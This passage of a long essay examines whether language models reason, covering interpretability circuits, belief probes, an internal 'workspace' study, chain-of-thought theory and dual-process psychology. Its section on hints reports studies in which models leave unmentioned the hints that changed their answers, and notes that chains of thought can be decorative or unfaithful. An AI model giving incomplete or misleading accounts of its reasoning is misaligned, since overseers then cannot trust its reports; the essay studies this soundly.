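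But 16 and 18 score almost as high, at 0.998. The network solves this problem by doing the same calculation on five circles at once, each turning at a different speed, and adding the scores. The table illustrates the idea with two circles, one turning 20 times as fast as the other.

| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
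| 34 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

On the fast circle, 17 is well separated from 18 but close to 34. The slow circle separates 17 from 34, so only the right answer scores well on both circles.

Training penalised large weights, and storing thousands of separate answers incurred a high penalty. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network during training by disabling either the general circuit or everything else. The circuit had formed before the jump in accuracy, so for a while the network had an ability that its test scores did not reflect. The jump came as the memorised answers faded.

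Beckmann and Queloz claim that this circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. The case for understanding is strong on a model-based account, for the same reason that it is stronger for EQUATION than for LOOK-UP. But the network cannot compute what 70 + 60 would be if the modulus were 114, which is the obvious "what if" question about this kind of addition, so its understanding, if we call it that, is very narrow. The circuit is also a general procedure of the kind a pocket calculator has, so it does not show that the network reasons unless we are willing to say that calculators reason too.

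Deployed models can use less tidy methods. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, it combines three mechanisms to get 95. One estimates that the sum is around 92, another determines that it ends in 95, and a third determines that its last digit is 5. These mechanisms work for many numbers, but their accuracy varies.

### General procedures that familiar content can override

Other circuits are more directly relevant to reasoning. If reasoning requires applying the same procedure to any content, researchers should be able to find a mechanism that handles unfamiliar content the same way as familiar content.

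A simple example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer toy model in 2021. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and "Michael" later reappears, this circuit makes "Jordan" more likely to come next. An early part of the network marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" reappears, a later part finds the token with that mark and copies it. The circuit also works with random tokens, so it is more than a learned association between the two names. Behavioural tests suggest that large models have similar circuits, but few people would count copying as reasoning.

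Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a harder task, training a toy transformer on short programs in which one variable could take its value from another. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, the model has to follow the chain to find that c is 5. The network learned to use its internal space like a computer's memory. Attention moved information between positions according to the program's structure, regardless of the variables or values. Early in training, the network had relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content.

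This is good evidence that training alone can produce a procedure of the kind Shea describes. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the procedure is also a bare inferential transition, because nobody has shown that the network's representations have sentence-like parts or that its operations follow a built-in logical rule.

In language models trained on ordinary text, G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that processes the form of a syllogism regardless of its subject. Knowledge elsewhere in the model can override this circuit. For example, a model given the premises that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions than to accept an equally valid argument that apples are fruits.

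People show the same bias. A model can still have a logical rule when that rule is overridden, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition of a built-in rule allows for interference, and knowledge about apples could be the interference. But the finding does undermine trust in the model's correct answers, because a correct answer to a familiar syllogism might come from the circuit, from knowledge about apples or from both, and it looks the same in each case.

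Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical of LLMs. They describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general rules, that work in parallel with little central control. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the kinds of mechanism by measuring how much small changes to different weights harmed performance across many inputs. Removing the parts that mattered little on average made models worse at reciting text verbatim and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a text the model could consult. So models appear to handle logic problems at least partly with mechanisms they share across tasks.

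### Looking for beliefs

On Boghossian's account, a system needs beliefs to reason. If an LLM believes that Paris is in France, some internal state should presumably mark "Paris is in France" as true. Researchers have looked for such a state by training probes on the model's activity as it processes true and false sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested such probes on the negations of the sentences and found that they did worse than chance, so the probes had learned something other than truth. For example, a probe that responded to the familiar pairing of Paris and France would classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

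The probes failed, but this doesn't show that the models have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method on different subjects, and influence what the model writes. The probes plainly fell short on logical fit. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein accept that LLMs have real internal representations but consider it debatable whether these are beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Someone who believes that Paris is in France doesn't usually stop believing it when the question is rephrased.

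Measuring how confident a model is raises a similar problem. A model might give "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "certainly" 30 per cent as the next token. These are probabilities of words, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into a degree of belief in the claim the words express. The taking condition is even harder to test, since good evidence that a model has a belief would not show that it drew a conclusion because it took its premises to support that conclusion.

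### Unspoken steps and the global workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented evidence about something closer to thinking. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all of them deployed models. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and specialised, but that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it. We can then report that information and reason with it.

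Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for internal states that dispose a model to produce particular words, now or later. For each layer l they computed an average,

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t],

where hₗ,t is the list of numbers for token t at that layer, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list would alter the second. They averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that the result would reflect a general tendency and not the needs of one sentence. Applied to a state inside the model, this gives a ranked list of words. They call the space of states that combine a few of these word-directions the J-space.

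For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping that step produced the answer that fits the new step in 54 per cent of cases for Haiku and 70 per cent for the other two models. Swapping the intermediate step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the step, rather than that the direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "8".

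Swapping "France" for "China" could likewise change the capital, the language and the continent that the model named, so the same representation serves several purposes. Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of subjects, where only 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Swaps of number words worked especially poorly.

In other experiments, Sonnet did something that resembles holding a thought in mind. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in its J-space. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones.

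Much of what the model does bypasses this space. After reading a passage in Spanish, Sonnet could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this space, it named French and Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word-directions at each position had little effect on how well the model judged sentiment or answered multiple-choice questions. The most extensive version reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step.

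In its own summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Tests on particular tasks cannot support a claim that broad. "J-space" is close to the kind of neutral name McDermott recommended, but "global workspace" and "higher-order cognitive functions" both need justification.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 active concepts, whereas human working memory usually holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 were related words, and that there were nearer six distinct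 ideas. The brain also sustains a thought by passing activity back and forth between regions, which a language model cannot do within a single forward pass. In the same document, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to human readers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates these concepts, although reasoning depends on such relations. The researchers cannot predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space, and they take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

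The unspoken spider is the best evidence so far that deployed LLMs think in the wide sense, if such internal states count as ideas. The citrus experiment is partial evidence of thinking in the narrow sense, because the model directs its processing as instructed, but the experiment does not show the model abandoning a failed line of thought. The spider case also shows one step of reasoning by the less demanding standards, since the model combines two facts to reach an answer. The model could still have memorised each fact, as in Lombrozo's example of the village, the river and the sea.

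Writing out the steps seems to reduce the model's need for this internal space. Removing the most active directions harmed Sonnet's performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

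## Is the written chain of thought the reasoning?

A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers. Claude depends less on its internal workspace when it writes out its working, which is some evidence that the text is its reasoning. But "the text is the reasoning" combines four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Does writing steps improve the answer? | Compare answers with and without the text |
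| Do the steps cause the answer? | Change a step and see whether the answer changes |
| Do the steps describe the computation? | Find out what influenced the answer and see whether the text mentions it |
| Are the steps valid? | Check each one against the rules of the problem |

Suppose a model has memorised that 12 pens at three for 2 euros cost 8 euros. It might still write that 12 pens make four groups of three and that four times two is eight. Those steps would be valid, but they would neither cause the answer nor describe how the model found it. If another model made a mistake in the second step and gave a wrong answer because of it, its written steps would be part of how it reached the answer, even though they were invalid.

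### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, each with a ball of a different colour under it. Someone swaps the cups two at a time and asks for the final order of the balls.

| Cups swapped | Order of the balls |
|---|---|
| None yet | red, blue, green, yellow, white |
| First and third | green, blue, red, yellow, white |
| Third and fifth | green, blue, white, yellow, red |
| Second and third | green, white, blue, yellow, red |
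| First and fifth | red, white, blue, yellow, green |

A model that has to start its answer immediately must work out the order in one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a long enough sequence would need more rounds than the layers allow. With four cups or fewer, there are methods that need the same number of rounds however many swaps there are. Nobody has found such a method for five cups, and most theorists believe none exists.

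The task is much easier for a model that can write, because it only has to read the previous row of the table and apply one swap to produce the next. The text serves as memory, and the model can run as many forward passes as it needs to write the rows. Writing also carries a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, so the model can do a long series of dependent steps.

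### What Merrill and Sabharwal proved

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which additional problems a transformer could solve if it wrote a given number of tokens before answering. That number depends on n, the length of the input.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer could solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes the five cups |
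| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at best |
| In proportion to n | Any task of tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the five cups |
| In proportion to n² | Also whether you can get from one web page to another by following links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, if its size grows only polynomially with the input and its components can take majority votes. The central result about writing is

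TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

If a simple theoretical computer called a Turing machine can solve a problem, some transformer can solve it by writing about as many tokens as the machine takes steps. In the proof, each token represents one step of the machine, and the transformer uses attention to recover from earlier tokens what the machine last stored at its current position. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the text.

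The proof relies on an idealised transformer. Its attention divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, its layers rescale their numbers in a slightly unusual way, and its arithmetic becomes more precise as the text gets longer. The claims about what a transformer can't do without writing also depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved.

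The result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also describes only how difficulty grows with length, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular model will fail at 50 swaps or 5,000. Still, it is a good reason to expect that writing can help a model the way a pencil helps with long division, though it may not always do so.

### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the written chain of thought with a row of dots and found that a model could still benefit. They trained a tiny Llama model, with 34 million weights, to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three items add up to 10, and so do the second digits. With 12 items of three digits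 each, the model got 66 per cent right when it answered at once, which was close to chance, and 100 per cent when it produced dots first.

The dots give the network more places to calculate. At one dot it can add the first and second items, and at another the first and third, since neither sum depends on the other. A later layer can then check for another item that cancels one of the sums.

Dots would not enable a model to solve the five-cup puzzle however many swaps there are. Every dot is the same token regardless of what the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots can still only solve problems in TC⁰.

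The tiny model also needed special training, in which half the examples contained dots and half contained written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. When it was trained on dots alone, it did no better than without dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions.

Some larger models now answer more accurately when meaningless tokens are added before the answer, even without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that the added tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. But the benefit does not simply grow with size. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, and the smallest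 gained most, up to 12.4 percentage points. Adding too many tokens made the models worse.

Brauer and colleagues could also read some of what DeepSeek was calculating. When they asked it to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, they could typically find the first number (74) in the network's activity at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

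They then compared dots with written steps on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, much as they do when the model answers at once. When the model wrote out the steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. If the model had found the answer first and made up the steps afterwards, we would expect the answer to be present from the start. The method could miss an answer held in some other form, but on this task the model seems to do much of the computation as it writes.

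The results with dots show that extra tokens can help regardless of what they mean. The words in an ordinary chain of thought may still do more than dots would.

### Training on the wrong maze's working

Kambhampati's group tested more directly whether the content of the chain of thought matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with about 380 million weights, to find a path through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* had solved each maze, and its log of squares explored served as the chain of thought. A* explores the most promising square first, ranking squares by the steps taken so far plus the horizontal and vertical distance left to the goal. Because the log follows exact rules, a program could check every line.

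The researchers trained three models, each on 500,000 mazes with no loops. The first model's training data contained only the mazes and their solutions. The second model's data also included the correct log for each maze. For the third, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze had its own correct solution but a different maze's log. They then tested all three models on several types of maze.

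| Test mazes | No logs | Correct logs | Shuffled logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Long corridors, few branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Writing a log helped the models a great deal, but it hardly mattered whether the logs in training belonged to the right maze. In a second set of models, trained on mazes with loops, the one trained with shuffled logs scored 89.1 per cent on such mazes, against 56.2 per cent for the one with correct logs.

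The shuffled logs were in the training data of a separate, third model. Quanta Magazine describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect ones, which could be misread as altering a finished model's working. The third model never saw a useful log, so nothing in its training would have taught it to use one, and it may have treated its own log as the tiny Llama treated dots. This doesn't show that the model trained on correct logs ignored them. As the researchers increased the proportion of shuffled logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness, but if content had made no difference at all, shuffling a few logs should not have lowered accuracy.

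The study also includes data on whether the logs were valid. The model with correct logs usually followed the algorithm, and 97.7 per cent of its right answers on familiar mazes came with a fully valid log. For the model trained on mazes with loops, the figure was 81.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers then raised that model's accuracy to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its right answers with valid logs fell to 43.4 per cent. One illegal line is enough to invalidate a log thousands of tokens long, so many of the invalid logs may have been mostly correct.

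### Changing one step at a time

Full-sized reasoning models write in ordinary language, which is harder to check, but researchers can still alter a step and see what happens. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, made the model answer immediately after that step, and measured how much less or more likely it was to give its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier numbers altered too, to see whether it could lead to the answer by itself. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

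TTS = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 90 to 70 per cent with the earlier steps intact, and from 40 to 30 per cent without them. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point.

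In the revised version of the paper, which covers newer models, nearly 30 per cent of steps were decorative for Nemotron3-Super-120B on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B. Many of these steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers. The model's check still gave the correct result, but the model did not use that result and answered wrongly.

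These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless. Because the model has to answer straight after the step, an early step that matters only through later ones can get a low score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such indirect effects. Accuracy held up fairly well when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but a deleted step, even an abandoned approach, may already have helped the model find the steps that remained.

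Removing the highest-scoring steps made the models' accuracy fall quickly. So an ordinary chain of thought includes some steps that the answer depends on and some that it doesn't depend on, and readers can't tell which are which from the text alone.

### Hints the text doesn't mention

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought describes what produced the answer by adding something that could influence the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

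In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), who reports these figures in *Lie to Me*, tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

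The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends on who or what judges the text, and on which text is judged. Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers that followed them, so someone who sees only the answer gets a worse account of what influenced it.

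A model that leaves out a hint has given an incomplete account, but the steps it wrote may still have contributed to its answer. Written steps are also least likely to be essential on multiple-choice questions, because a model can often choose an option without writing anything. When a model has to track hundreds of cup swaps, an accurate answer is more likely to depend on what it wrote. We therefore can't infer from low scores on hints how faithful a model's written reasoning is in a long calculation.

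### People also misreport their reasons

Defenders of LLMs can reply that people do the same. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

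A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier closely resembles the tests with hints. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Many then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, usually within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them to explain how they found the solution. One psychology professor explained his by saying he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

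The professor's mistaken account of how he solved the problem is no reason to deny that he was thinking. Likewise, an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't show that the model didn't reason. The model that worked out how many legs a spider has wrote no steps, but it combined two facts to get the answer.

But the comparison is limited, because Maier's subjects gave their explanations afterwards, so a false explanation could not have affected the solution. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the input that produces it. It is more like long division on paper, where people do not usually misreport how they got the result. The comparison also counts against treating a fluent chain of thought as proof of reasoning. If the professor's clear and sincere explanation was a poor guide to what had happened in his head, a model's clear explanation may be too.

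### Approximate retrieval, or reasoning like a human

Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models do approximate retrieval, which would explain why text can help even when its content seems irrelevant. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, he compares the chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may work better than unrelated ones, but in his account both help by making the model more likely to produce text like the solutions it has seen.

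If he is right, the meaning of the intermediate text should often not matter, so foreign words, a fake "aha" or even dots could work too. Models should also improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results and training can supply many worked examples. And they should fail on problems that go too far beyond those examples. The maze results fit the last prediction. A model trained on correct logs of up to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes with logs in that range, but only 16.2 per cent of those whose logs would be 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long.

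However, improvement in checkable subjects and failure on longer problems are only weak evidence for his hypothesis. A model that had learned a general but unreliable procedure would also improve where it got clear feedback, and its errors would also build up over a long problem, as they may have done in the Tower of Hanoi. The prediction about meaning better distinguishes the two explanations, but the evidence on it is mixed. The results with dots and shuffled logs support it. The steps that Zhao and colleagues found to be important count against it, because a passage with a slightly altered number is just as good a reminder of similar solutions.

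Kambhampati also argues that an LLM is unlikely to describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because describing the reasoning is much harder than guessing the solution. This is plausible if the text is a report on a calculation that happens elsewhere. But in the five cups example, writing the next row is far easier than guessing the last one.

Bubeck, of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether anything outside the chain of thought, such as the proof-checking program Lean, had helped produce the Erdős result, he answered that the model reasons as a human would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean." He told the interviewer to look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary of it rather than the original text.

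Even the original text would not have shown by itself that the model reasoned in the way the text described. The maze model trained on shuffled logs wrote what looked like records of a search algorithm, but none was a valid search of the maze it was solving. William Merrill, who worked on both the dots experiment and the proof about written steps, told Quanta Magazine that nothing ensures that a chain of thought means anything. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning even encourages models to make their chains of thought faithful.

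A version of the cups example could help decide between the two views. Researchers could let a model write half the table, swap two of the balls in the last row, and let it continue. If it then gave exactly the order that follows from the altered row, and kept doing so row after row with any objects, it would be applying a procedure to what it had written. The text would then be part of its reasoning, at least for those who think reasoning means following one procedure whatever the content. If it gave the original answer instead, it must have worked out that answer without relying on the altered row. The score that Zhao and colleagues use separates these views less cleanly because it measures how likely the old answer remains, not whether the new one follows from the change.

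## Fast and slow responses

Many language models can either answer immediately or write a long chain of thought first. Researchers often compare the two with intuition and deliberation in people, a contrast that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). If the comparison holds, a model that writes at length before answering is doing something like stopping to think. But psychologists disagree about what separates the two kinds of thinking in people, and about whether there are two kinds.

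### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed an early dual-process theory of reasoning in 1975, based on Wason's card task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When the rule was that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other, most people chose the A and the 4, which is wrong. When the rule was that a card with an A does not have a 4, most chose the same two cards, which is right. They gave plausible reasons both times. Wason and Evans suggested that one process picked the cards the rule mentioned and another produced the reasons.

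*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version of dual-process theory in which Type 1 processing quickly supplies a default response and Type 2 processing may intervene to change it. Evans and Stanovich define the two types by only a few features. Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store in which people hold a phone number or a carried digit. It also involves cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from what one believes. Type 1 processing doesn't need working memory and is autonomous, so it runs whenever something triggers it. For example, a fluent reader can't look at a stop sign without reading it.

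Other features only tend to go with one type. Type 2 processing is usually slower, more conscious and more controlled, and it more often follows abstract rules and gives the right answer. But Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that fast processing must be Type 1, or that Type 1 causes all the errors. Someone can apply a rule quickly and carelessly, and an expert's intuition can be right.

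Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999. He and Evans have since dropped them because the labels suggest that fast and slow responses come from exactly two systems in the brain, but Type 1 processing covers many unrelated processes.

Some of the evidence for two types of thinking comes from belief bias. In experiments from 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but 56 per cent of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71 and 10 per cent. By themselves, these results show only that both logic and belief affect people's judgments, and a single process could weigh both. The better evidence is that people relied more on belief and less on logic when they had to hurry or hold something else in memory. If those conditions had merely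 made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of belief too.

### Whether there are really two kinds

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. They object, among other things, that the features usually listed for each system don't reliably occur together. Two other critics, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, point out that six pairs of opposites, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while a strict two-system theory permits only two.

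Evans and Stanovich answer that nobody holds the strict theory, and that one defining difference is enough to establish two types. This keeps the distinction but makes it less informative, because we can no longer infer much about the process behind a response from the fact that it was fast. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, objects that their resulting model looks much like the single-process model they reject.

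Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber reject the idea of two mechanisms more directly. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view as being that reasoning is itself intuitive inference, applied to reasons. When you work through an argument, you rely at each step on an intuition that the reason supports the claim. On this view, deliberation can't independently check intuition, because it consists of intuitions.

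After some thirty years of this debate, De Neys (2021) concluded that no good evidence settles whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. He has since focused on how people switch between them. Experiments suggest that people often sense a conflict even when they go on to give the wrong intuitive answer. If only deliberation could detect the error, people would already have to be deliberating to know that they should start. De Neys proposes that people also have intuitions about logic and simple arithmetic. When two intuitions conflict and neither is clearly stronger, the person becomes uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty falls far enough. Critics reply that people may not need a switch if both kinds of processing can run at the same time.

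### The bat and the ball

The best-known question with a tempting wrong answer comes from Shane Frederick's 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Many people answer 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

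*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to explain human thinking by comparison with LLMs. In this theory, one network produces both answers. "10 cents" is a short, highly probable continuation of the question, while "5 cents" comes at the end of a longer chain that sets up the two equations. Someone who has to rehearse digits at the same time does worse because the digits keep interrupting the chain.

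They also reinterpret De Neys's conflict as a state in which a network gives substantial probability to two incompatible continuations. Entropy measures this conflict as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each continuation. If "10" and "5" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. At 0.98 and 0.02, it is only about 0.14 bits. A system could start deliberating whenever the entropy passed some threshold, but it would still miss its most confident mistakes, because entropy is low whenever one answer has a probability near 1, even if that answer is wrong.

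Earlier LLMs often made the same mistake as people. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that the larger of these models were more likely to give the tempting wrong answer to problems of this kind. But the ChatGPT models of that year usually answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out any steps. So a model's immediate answer is not necessarily the one a hasty person would give.

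The original bat-and-ball problem is now a poor test because its solution is all over the web. A changed version is more revealing. If the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that repeats the famous solution will say 5. The strongest models of 2026 largely handled school maths problems that researchers had reworded, but did much worse when the changes made a problem impossible. To test both abilities, someone could also ask about a bat that costs $1.20 more than the ball when the two cost $1.10 together, which is impossible because the ball would need a negative price.

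### Does a long chain of thought count as Type 2?

Jang and colleagues give the usual comparison, in which LLMs began with fast, System 1 answers and are moving towards slow, System 2 reasoning as they learn to work step by step. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, written for engineers, Roitman (2026) instead calls LLMs "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token after another. He reserves "System 1" for programs that classify an input in a single pass, such as spam filters. Both comparisons rely on speed, which Evans and Stanovich don't count as a defining feature.

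The comparison works best for speed. An answer that follows 5,000 tokens of intermediate text takes about 5,000 more forward passes than an immediate one. But a model can also be slow without deliberating, since generating meaningless dots before the answer adds forward passes.

The idea of effort applies less well to LLMs. A person can concentrate harder on a problem without spending longer on it. A standard LLM uses the same layers in every forward pass, whether the next token is obvious or difficult, so greater effort can only mean more tokens. Leibo and colleagues accept this and define cognitive demand as the length of the chain. Evans and Stanovich would probably compare a model's "low", "medium" and "high" effort settings with what they call modes, which are more or less careful styles of Type 2 thinking and, unlike types, vary continuously.

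Working memory does define Type 2 processing, but the comparison with LLMs is mixed. The chain of thought holds intermediate results, as working memory does, but it is more like a sheet of paper because a model can look back at thousands of tokens. Immediate answers can depend on temporary storage too, such as the internal workspace in which Claude held the unspoken "spider". If that workspace is the closest thing an LLM has to working memory, some fast answers rely on it more than slow ones do.

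Decoupling is harder to assess. A chain of thought may contain "suppose the ball costs 10 cents" followed by a correct refutation, which looks like hypothetical thinking. Researchers would have to find a difference in the model's internal states, or in how it later uses the two kinds of statement, to show that it keeps the supposition apart from what it treats as true.

In Evans and Stanovich's theory, a default answer comes first and deliberation may override it, but a reasoning model doesn't have to produce a default. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for Brauer and colleagues' equations, it showed no sign of having an answer from the start.

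Both modes can also run on the same network, as in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, which use identical weights for a reasoning mode and a direct mode. Evans and Stanovich say that a true dual-process theory implies distinct cognitive and neurological systems, so shared weights count against the comparison unless the two modes use different circuits. Shared weights fit the single-process view better. In 2007 William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo proposed a similar account of people's judgments about one another, in which one network gives quick or considered responses depending on how much reflection goes into them. LLMs show that one network can produce both kinds of response, but not that the human brain works this way.

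### Who decides how long to think

In Stanovich's model, Type 2 processing has two levels. One is the capacity to carry out deliberate thinking, which intelligence tests measure. The other is the tendency to start it, for instance by looking for more evidence before deciding. An intelligent person can lack this tendency and wrongly answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. With LLMs, the decision to think longer may come from outside the model.

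The user can choose between a fast and a slow response by selecting a "thinking" mode or asking for steps. A developer can choose in advance by limiting the chain of thought to, for example, 1,500 tokens. At that limit, software inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, and the model has to answer. A separate program can also decide. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that analyzed each request and sent it either to a fast model or to a reasoning model. In all these cases, the model that answers has not judged whether the question needs more thought.

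The model makes the decision itself when it produces the end marker after 50 tokens for one question and 5,000 for another. Training can teach it to do this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a right answer earns the same after 50 tokens as after 5,000, so nothing discourages unnecessary text. A developer can add a cost for length:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus λL,

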